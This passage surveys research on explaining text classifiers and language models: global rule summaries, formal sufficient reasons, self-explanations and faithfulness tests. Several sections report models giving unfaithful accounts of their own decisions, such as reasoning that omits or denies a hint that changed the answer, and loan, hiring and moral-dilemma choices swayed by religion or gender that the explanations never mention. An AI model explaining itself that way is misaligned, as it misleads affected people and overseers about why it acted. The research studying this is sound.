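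Looking at more explanations helps, but less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues simulated users who inspect 1, 10 or 30 sentences, chosen at random or by submodular pick. Some of these users start from an expectation, for example that words of above-average positivity have above-average scores, and use the examples to set the numbers. Others have no expectations and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores they saw. A last group makes a separate rule for each word. The table gives the validity of their rules on new sentences, in percent, with random choice first and submodular pick second:

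| Rule | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, from an expectation | 63 / 72 | 71 / 61 | 66 / 64 |
| Stop words, from an expectation | 58 / 45 | 56 / 47 | 57 / 50 |
| Positive words, from observed scores | 45 / 63 | 75 / 78 | 82 / 88 |
| Stop words, from observed scores | 73 / 63 | 84 / 72 | 86 / 82 |
| A rule for each word | 41 / 51 | 68 / 66 | 78 / 73 |

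Results from one random sentence depend heavily on luck. For positive words, the standard deviation of validity between runs was 25 to 32 points. The rules based on expectations hardly improve with more examples, presumably because the expectations are wrong. The rules based on observed scores do improve, but mostly because their ranges get wider. The 88% in the third row has a sharpness of only 17%, so a random word's score would fall in the range 83% of the time. With 30 sentences, the word-by-word approach produces more than 500 rules, and similar words often have very different ranges.

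Submodular pick has lower validity than random choice in 10 of the 15 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way it selects for variety, which leaves common words underrepresented. Examples that show a user many different words may be a poor sample for estimating how often a rule holds.

Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing a better set of rules, using 300 sentences and a tool that adjusts the ranges automatically. Nine rules covered every word in 1,910 other sentences, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%, meaning a random score would have been in the predicted range about 74% of the time. They call the result "only a crude understanding".

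Unexpectedly, stop words needed a range of about −0.07 to 0.12, which leans positive. SHAP measures a word's effect by hiding it, and hiding stop words makes a sentence ungrammatical, which apparently shifts the classifier's prediction toward negative. Few people would guess this from a handful of explanations.

ExSum works with importance scores from a trained classifier, not with rationales that a model has learned to select. One could adapt the idea to the 2016 model with a rule such as "the generator selects color words in reviews of a beer's appearance". The rule's validity would be the share of color words that the generator selects. In both cases, the rules predict explanations, not labels. If SHAP is unfaithful to the classifier, even a perfect set of ExSum rules describes only SHAP's behavior. Rules about single words also miss how words interact, which Zhou and colleagues suggest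 may be why their rules were so imprecise.

### Rules that predict the labels

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, built rules that predict a classifier's labels directly. Their method, GELPE, starts from local explanations of a BERT classifier and works as follows:

1. Average each word's importance scores over many texts, and keep the $K$ highest-scoring words for each label.
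2. Describe every text by which of these words, and which pairs of them close together, it contains.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labels that BERT predicts for the texts.
4. Turn each branch of the tree into a rule.

Averaging the scores in the first step matters because adding them up instead can rank a word with little influence that occurs 5,000 times above a very influential word that occurs 10 times.

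Some of the rules for YouTube comments identify spam by words such as "subscribe" and its misspelling "suscribe". Agiollo and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test texts for which the rules and BERT gave the same label. With LIME scores and $K = 50$, fidelity was 88%, using 32 rules that averaged about seven conditions each. With $K = 150$, fidelity rose to 94%, but the number of rules rose to 57 and the average to more than nine conditions.

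Harder tasks gave worse results. For the moral values expressed in tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, the best fidelity was 77%, which required 369 rules with about 18 conditions each. For tweets about Hurricane Sandy, it was 63%. Fidelity reached 96% for tweets about protests in Baltimore, but it can also be high because one label is very common, in which case a single rule that always gives that label would do well. These results fit the earlier worry that a complex network may have no description that is both short and accurate, at least when it can mention only words and pairs of words.

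The rules also depend on the method used to score words. Agiollo and colleagues compared seven such methods and found that most hardly agreed, even after averaging over many texts. On the YouTube comments with $K = 50$, rules built from SHAP scores matched BERT's predictions only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. Rules built from LIME scores matched them 88% of the time.

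In GELPE, local explanations only supply the vocabulary. The rules come from fitting a tree to BERT's labels for many texts, and this step could use a vocabulary chosen some other way. Other methods keep more of the local explanations. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) start with the simple models that methods like LIME fit around single inputs. They select a small set of these that together imitate the original model, and report that five are enough for many problems. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that grade texts. It combines local rules of the form "this label because of these concepts, despite those" into a graph, then verifies the combined explanation.

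### Local and global reasons

All of these methods work from a sample of texts. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask what one could learn from the local explanations of every possible input. They describe an input $x$ by a list of features that are either 1 or 0, such as whether a message contains "refund". A set of features $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the prediction $f(x)$ if

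$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ has the values of $x$ for the features in $S$ and those of $z$ for all others. In other words, fixing the features in $S$ fixes the prediction, whatever happens to the rest.

Bassan and colleagues' definition of a sufficient reason is stricter than sufficiency in the ERASER benchmark, which only deletes words. Suppose a classifier flags messages that contain "refund" but not "thanks". For "I want a refund", the word "refund" passes the deletion test, but it is not a sufficient reason because adding "thanks" would change the prediction. The sufficient reason has to include the absence of "thanks", which no extractive rationale can highlight.

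A global sufficient reason is a set $S$ of features that is a local sufficient reason for every input, so two messages that agree on the features in $S$ always get the same label. A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values, if changed, can change the prediction for one input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) relates contrastive reasons to counterfactual explanations, which give a similar input with a different prediction.

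Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest set of features sharing at least one feature with every local contrastive reason, over all inputs, is a smallest global sufficient reason. This holds because if a set $S$ misses some contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason can alter the prediction while $S$ stays fixed, so $S$ isn't sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ isn't sufficient for some input, then some change outside $S$ alters the prediction, and the changed features are a contrastive reason that $S$ misses.

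For the complaint classifiers, only two features matter, so four messages represent all the possible cases. The table lists the contrastive reasons from which no word can be dropped:

| Message | A ("refund" or "broken") | C ("refund" and "broken") |
|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund" | Flagged: {refund} | Not flagged: {broken} |
| "It arrived broken" | Flagged: {broken} | Not flagged: {refund} |
| "I want a refund because it arrived broken" | Flagged: {refund, broken} | Flagged: {refund}, {broken} |
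| "Where is my parcel?" | Not flagged: {refund}, {broken} | Not flagged: {refund, broken} |

For A, the first two messages show that the global set must contain both "refund" and "broken", and every other reason in the column contains at least one of these words. The same is true for C. For B, {refund} is always the only contrastive reason, so the global set is {refund}.

The global set therefore separates A from B but not A from C. "Refund or broken" and "refund and broken" are different rules with the same list of features. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 possible rules, and the 10 that depend on both features share this list. With three features, 218 of 256 rules share one list. To identify a classifier's rule, one needs its label for every combination of the listed features, and a list of 20 words has over a million combinations.

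Bassan and colleagues distinguish their global reasons from reasons others have called "absolute", which specify the values of some features and the label that results. For A, "refund is present" is an absolute reason for flagging a message, and so is "broken is present". For C, the message must contain both words. These rules do separate A from C. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) likewise defines a global sufficient reason for a label as a logical formula such that every input satisfying it gets that label.

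The theorem requires the contrastive reasons for all inputs, including combinations of words that no customer would write. A reader who has only A's explanation for the message with both words has just one contrastive reason, {refund, broken}. The set {refund} shares a word with it, so {refund} would wrongly seem to be enough.

Ordinary rationales are closer to sufficient reasons than to contrastive ones, so collecting them gives different information about the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags messages that contain at least two of the words "refund", "broken" and "late". Its label depends on all three, so the global sufficient reason is {refund, broken, late}. The minimal local sufficient reasons are all pairs of these words, and any two of the words, such as {refund, broken}, include at least one from every pair. Those two words omit one that the classifier uses, but according to the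 other half of Bassan and colleagues' theorem they form a global contrastive reason, which means that changing whether they appear can alter the prediction for any message.

### Whether the local or the global reason is harder to find

One might expect a global explanation to be harder to compute than a local one, since it has to hold for every input. Bassan and colleagues show that this depends on the type of model. The task in the table is to decide whether there is a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features:

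| Model | Local | Global | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | Global |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Local |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete | Local |

Computers can solve polynomial-time problems in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Problems that are $\Sigma_2^P$-complete are thought to be harder still.

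In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to a total. Suppose "refund" adds 3, "broken" adds 2 and "thanks" subtracts 1, and the model flags messages with a total of at least 2. "Refund" is a sufficient reason for flagging a message if the total stays at 2 or more when the other words take their least favorable values. With "broken" absent and "thanks" present, the total is 2, so "refund" is sufficient. This test is easy for one message, but a global reason has to pass it for every combination of values its features can take, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations.

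For decision trees and neural networks, the number of candidates matters more. One prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. If a classifier flags messages that contain at least 10 of 20 listed words, and a message contains all 20, then any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, which makes 184,756 in total. But Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which in this example is the full list of 20.

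This is because the set consists of exactly the features that can change some prediction on their own. If two inputs have different labels, changing the first into the second one feature at a time must change the label at some step, and the feature changed at that step belongs in the global set. A simple procedure that starts with all the features and drops each unnecessary one therefore ends with the same set whatever order it checks them in, while the local version can end with a different reason for each order.

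For a decision tree, the check at each step is quick because it only requires comparing pairs of branches. For a neural network, even one check is coNP-complete, so the global task is still hard, though easier than the local one. Bassan and colleagues suggest using neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove whether a network can behave in a certain way. The number of calls to a verifier would grow only in proportion to the number of features, but each call could take a very long time for a large language model.

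These definitions also allow no exceptions, so a word belongs in the global set if it changes the prediction for even one strange message. For a network trained on text, that set could include nearly the whole vocabulary. Bassan and colleagues also consider a looser measure, the share of inputs for which a set of features preserves the prediction. Computing this share is about equally hard for local and global explanations. It is easy for decision trees but very hard for linear models and neural networks.

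*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies the related task of finding a set of features that is good by such a probabilistic standard. Under certain assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, a greedy algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best global solution, while no such approximation is possible for the local task. The output is again a set of features that divides the inputs into regions, and one still has to run the classifier to find the label for each region.

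## 2023 to 2026: language models asked to highlight or to explain

Before about 2023, getting a rationale meant training a generator, collecting thousands of human explanations or running software that scores words. With a language model trained to follow instructions, a user only has to add a line to the prompt. For example, the user can ask whether a film review is positive, which words show this, and why. The same model then writes a label, an extractive rationale and an abstractive one, without any training on rationales for that task. Researchers call such rationales self-explanations.

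The words a language model quotes look like a rationale from the 2016 model, but that model's encoder received only the selected words. A language model receives the whole review and often gives the label before quoting from it, so even if it quotes "fantastic", the label may have come from "movie". Models also sometimes list words that are not in the text, as *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) notes.

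### Highlights on request

The latest version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model classified texts and picked out the words that supported its answers. The models judged the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, looked for signs of forced labor in news articles averaging 945 tokens, and decided whether Wikipedia passages support or refute claims about climate change. For the film reviews and news articles, they had to explain only their correct answers.

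The table shows the best model's F1 on the labels, averaged over the classes, and the range of agreement (kappa) between the models' highlights and people's.

| Task | Best label score | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 0.99–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
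| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate passages | 0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was higher where a few keywords were enough to identify the answer, such as "hours" for overtime. The low figures for climate passages are partly due to the task, since the human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36. Mistral's agreement also fell to 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, although it still labeled nearly all of those sentences correctly.

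To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle hid the highlighted words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to that of the alternative. They did the same with words chosen by people and by two attribution methods, which use gradients to score every token in the prompt. Hiding the models' own highlights caused the steepest drop, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens, and these highlights were at least as good as the human ones.

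The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to tokens irrelevant to the question, such as the marker that opens the text. In news articles, they also gave high scores to "Reuters", "CNN" and other traces of the publisher. A network may depend on an opening marker to process its input, so a high score for it could be faithful but useless as a reason.

The comparison favors the highlights, however. Highlights don't rank their words, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order of removal that lowered the probability fastest, while the attribution methods had to use their own rankings. The drop was less pronounced when they removed the highlighted words in random order. The result therefore shows that the highlights contain influential words, but not that a model can tell which of them matter most.

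### An earlier study with the opposite result

Fayyaz and colleagues concluded in 2024 that attribution methods are more faithful than prompting. In each text, they hid as many words as people had highlighted, and counted how often the model's label changed. The table gives the percentage of changed labels for Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in that order. The first column is for e-SNLI after further training on the task. The second is for medical biographies without further training, where the task is to name the person's occupation.

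| Words hidden | e-SNLI, trained on the task | Biographies, not trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by prompting | 16 / 33 / 22 | 19 / 21 / 37 |
| Chosen by input × gradient | 41 / 46 / 46 | 28 / 37 / 29 |
| Chosen at random | 27 / 27 / 28 | 6 / 16 / 5 |
| Highlighted by people | 50 / 50 / 51 | 44 / 50 / 41 |
| All | 69 / 57 / 81 | 100 / 71 / 68 |

On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named did worse than random ones. This may be partly because the models failed to follow instructions. When a model names too few words, or words that aren't in the text, fewer words are hidden than with a random choice.

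The extra training was needed because the original models were right on 31% to 38% of e-SNLI pairs, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Hiding every word did not change any of Mistral's or Llama 2's labels, so no highlight could have passed the test.

But this training probably also put the prompted highlights at a disadvantage, because it taught the models to label sentence pairs, not to explain the labels. After it, Llama 3's prompted highlights on e-SNLI agreed less with people's (F1 fell from 43 to 30), while those from input × gradient agreed slightly more (F1 rose from 45 to 49). Brandl and Eberle used models without such training, left out wrong answers on the tasks they tested for faithfulness, and put the highlighted words in their most effective order. Each of these choices could help self-explanations.

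The biographies are the closest the two studies come to a shared case, because the untrained models were already 83% to 90% accurate on them. Llama 3's own highlights beat input × gradient there, as Brandl and Eberle's results would suggest, but Mistral's and Llama 2's did not. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two approaches.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) favors attribution, but its evidence is indirect. Nine language models rated teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7 and named the ten most influential sentences. SHAP selected ten sentences for smaller networks trained on the same task. The two selections shared one or two sentences on average. They explain different models, so the small overlap doesn't show that either is wrong.

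When Bueno and colleagues removed the chosen sentences one by one, the rating by the largest language model, Qwen3 235B, changed by an average of 0.039 points per sentence. The best result for SHAP on a smaller network was 0.033. Most of the other language models did worse than Qwen3, and removing the sentences they chose had little effect on the smaller networks' ratings. These averages may understate how much the sentences mattered, because increases and decreases cancel out.

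### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

To test a written reason, which they can't delete from the input, researchers can change the input and see whether the reason changes too. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a helper model to insert words that would change a classifier's prediction. If the prediction changed and the new explanation didn't mention the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. They found unfaithful explanations for up to 46% of inputs, and for up to 59% when they also tried random insertions. The classifiers were small by current standards and had learned to explain from human examples.

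*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. In one, a teacher warns students to behave in a museum, and the hypothesis is that the teacher wants the class to enjoy the trip. The model labelled this "neutral". When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction". Its explanation, that being quiet contradicts enjoying the trip exultantly, passes the test.

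In the other example, a man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After "building" became "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation sounds reasonable, but it applies equally to the first version, where the man was also sweeping the ground.

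A model can pass the 2023 test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that always includes the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Let $T$ be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $F$ the share of uninfluential ones they mention, and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones. The correlation between influence and mention is

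$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T - F)}{\sqrt{(Tk + F)\left((1 - T)k + (1 - F)\right)}}$$

Mentioning everything makes $T$ and $F$ equal, so it earns no credit. But the score also depends on what share of insertions are influential. Suppose a model mentions 70% of influential words and 10% of the others. If half of all insertions are influential, $\phi$ is 0.61. If only 2% are, $\phi$ is 0.27, although the model mentions words at the same rates. This matters in practice because on one dataset only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer.

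Their alternative score, F-AUROC, depends only on $T$ and $F$ and combines results from prompts that ask for shorter or longer explanations. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. The model in the example would get 0.8 in both cases.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations on every measure. They caution that these were ordinary commonsense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the convincing ones. The result may not hold when a model has a reason people would disapprove of.

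### Reasons left out of hiring and loan decisions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues studied hidden influences on models' step-by-step reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that when they added text suggesting a particular answer, the models' answers shifted, but the reasoning didn't mention the added text. Later reasoning models sometimes even produced text denying the presence of a hint that had affected their answer.

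Reasoning of this kind comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can still omit something that mattered. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in seven models from 2025, which decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads some applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style.
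2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test reasons about each version and decides.
4. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute, in the pairs where the decision changed.

They report an attribute if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the changed pairs.

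Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed the decision. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women, typically by about three to five points, without citing gender.

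Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to favor or disfavor certain attributes. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. It can still mistake a side effect of the rewriting for the attribute itself, and they discarded 42% of the proposed attributes after checking for this.

A model can also mention a detail but misstate its role in the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned biases because it brought up demographic details far more often than the other models. In loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which the procedure counts as a mention. If the detail did affect the decision, such a statement is more misleading than not mentioning the detail at all.

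*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the opposite objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. No short explanation can list everything that affected an answer. But this is a weak defense in the loan example, where only religion differed between the two applications.

### Training models to mention what mattered

The insertion test can also be used to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if told that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.

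The correlation $\phi$ rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. Half of the insertions were influential, so always or never mentioning the word would have scored zero. Simpler training, in which the models only answered yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer, gave correlations of about 0.55, but those models still failed to mention the word when asked to explain their answers. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which may be an error.

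Cheah and colleagues computed each word's influence once, from the model as it was before training. The trained model may answer differently, so part of the gain could come from its answers shifting to match the old labels. The explanations also became shorter. A model could also do well here without any access to its own processing, by learning what sort of word tends to change an answer, such as "secretly", which an outsider would pick too.

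Models can also propose their own edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their answer flips, then checks whether it does. The edit should be small, since replacing a positive review with a negative one would flip almost any answer and explain nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models' edits tend to be either larger than necessary or too small to flip the answer.

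### Whether the tests suit language models

All these tests compare outputs with other outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) questions whether this measures faithfulness or only whether a model is consistent with itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026), an opinion paper, argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Its argument starts from three assumptions behind such tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

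Language models complicate the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, because one model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, whether or not a certain word is present. Two runs, one with the word and one without, will disagree 32% of the time, and anyone comparing only those two runs could wrongly conclude that the word influenced the answer. Repeating the runs largely solves this problem. Siegel and colleagues reduced it by always taking the most probable output, and Arcuschin and colleagues by requiring a consistent shift over many applications.

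Another assumption is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only when the reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Perhaps the meaning of "greyish" did not affect the decision about the sweeping man, and any added word would have had the same effect. If so, the explanation would still be misleading, because it presents the answer as a sensible inference when it depended on an irrelevant detail. Inserting other words in the same place would help to settle whether the meaning mattered.

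The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or may refuse to answer when hiding words makes the text look strange. They concede that if the answer stays the same after words are hidden, this can be evidence against an explanation in which those words matter.

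They propose also judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning how much the explanations help people make informed decisions. For example, a language model could put a technical explanation into plain words, or give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let the doctor decide. Researchers could measure whether people decide more accurately, or make fewer harmful errors, with the explanation than without it. The paper reports no such experiments.

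Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for the doctor, who needs the evidence to be true and relevant, whether or not the model relied on it. But it is right for a loan applicant. An applicant told that a high debt-to-income ratio caused the rejection might spend a year paying off debt, even though the model would have approved the same finances if a sentence about religion had been different.

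## 2023 to 2026: testing whether a rationale predicts other answers

Sun and colleagues claim that rationales explain only individual inputs. If they are right, reading a model's reason for one answer should not help anyone predict its answer to a different question. Any improvement in predictions would mean the reason contained some information about how the model treats other inputs. Since 2023, several teams have tested this on language models. They measure what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer (a person or another language model) who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs on changed or related inputs.

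Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score used the same input for the explanation and the prediction, so an explanation could help the observer just by giving away the answer. It is much harder for an explanation to do this when the observer has to predict the answer to a new question.

### What an explanation implies for other questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the test to freely written explanations. In its simplest example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the explanation passes, even though penguins can't fly, because the aim is only to predict the model's answer.

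GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also considers pork belly hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it was.

To run the test at scale, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. An observer then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each of them. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions for which it implies an answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Then

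$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{the average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C^*$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The other four questions don't count.

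One of the three similarity measures is the share of content words that two questions have in common. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six distinct content words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that implied answers only to questions this similar would have a generality of 0.5. One that also applied to questions about other foods and cities would score higher.

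Observers had to use their own general knowledge to fill gaps in the explanations. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, because pigs are omnivores. A model that did not classify pigs as omnivores could answer "no" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the test would still count this as a failure.

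Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and on choosing which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On the choice between replies, where GPT-4 also served as the observer, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks. Precision was similar whether the models reasoned before answering or explained their answers afterward.

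It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the explanations, because nobody made predictions without them. An observer who ignored the explanation and gave the correct answer would match a model whenever the model was right. On StrategyQA, the models were right 75.9% of the time on average, and precision averaged 79.8%. If the models were about as accurate on the follow-up questions, the explanations may have added only a few points. On the choice between replies, the models were right only 66.7% of the time but precision averaged 89.0%, so knowing the correct answer can't account for most of that result.

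Precision did depend on what the explanation said, though. When Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between different people's ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

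### Measuring the gain

To isolate the contribution of the explanation, one can have the observer predict twice, once without it and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their score, the normalized simulatability gain, is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

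where the two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.30. In other words, explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means that the observer makes no errors with the explanation, and a negative score means that explanations made the predictions worse.

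One of their examples resembles the earlier classifiers A and B, which agree on "I want a refund" but follow different rules. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude's rationale emphasized her low salary in an entry-level position, given her age and degree. The follow-up question was about a similar employee with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 switched to "no", but Claude still answered "yes".

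All five observers, themselves language models, predicted both answers correctly from the two models' own explanations. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the explanations, all five got both answers wrong. In this case, a written reason for one answer distinguished two models that had given the same answer, which counts against the claim that it could explain only that answer.

The full test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six were tables of facts about people, turned into short descriptions. The task was to predict, for example, heart disease, income or whether an employee would leave. The two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Both came from the real dataset, which avoided impossible combinations such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

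Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The table gives the results for six of them, averaged over the five observers:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
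| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

The table includes the lowest and highest of all 18 scores, 11.0% and 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, had the highest score.

No observer could have reached 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would score 77.8%, while observers given its explanations scored 35.6%. Most of their errors therefore weren't caused by this inconsistency.

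Some of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. A general warning that answers change less often than expected might have achieved part of this improvement. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained least from them, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

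### Explanations that misled every observer

On 5% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The count doesn't exclude pairs the observers would have gotten wrong anyway, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

The models' rationales were clearly misleading in one of the moral dilemmas. A self-driving car with failed brakes could continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited a principle against taking active measures that cause direct harm, and GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving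 would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

The stated principle implies the same choice in both versions. The actual choices fit a preference for sparing women, which neither explanation mentions. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but two models making the same switch is suggestive. The dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of the seven datasets, averaging 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%, meaning observers did considerably better without its explanations.

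In an income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. It changed its answer when the woman was Black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example shows that the explanation left something out, but not which feature. Across the income dataset, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant facts and were not hiding social bias.

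### Explanations from another model

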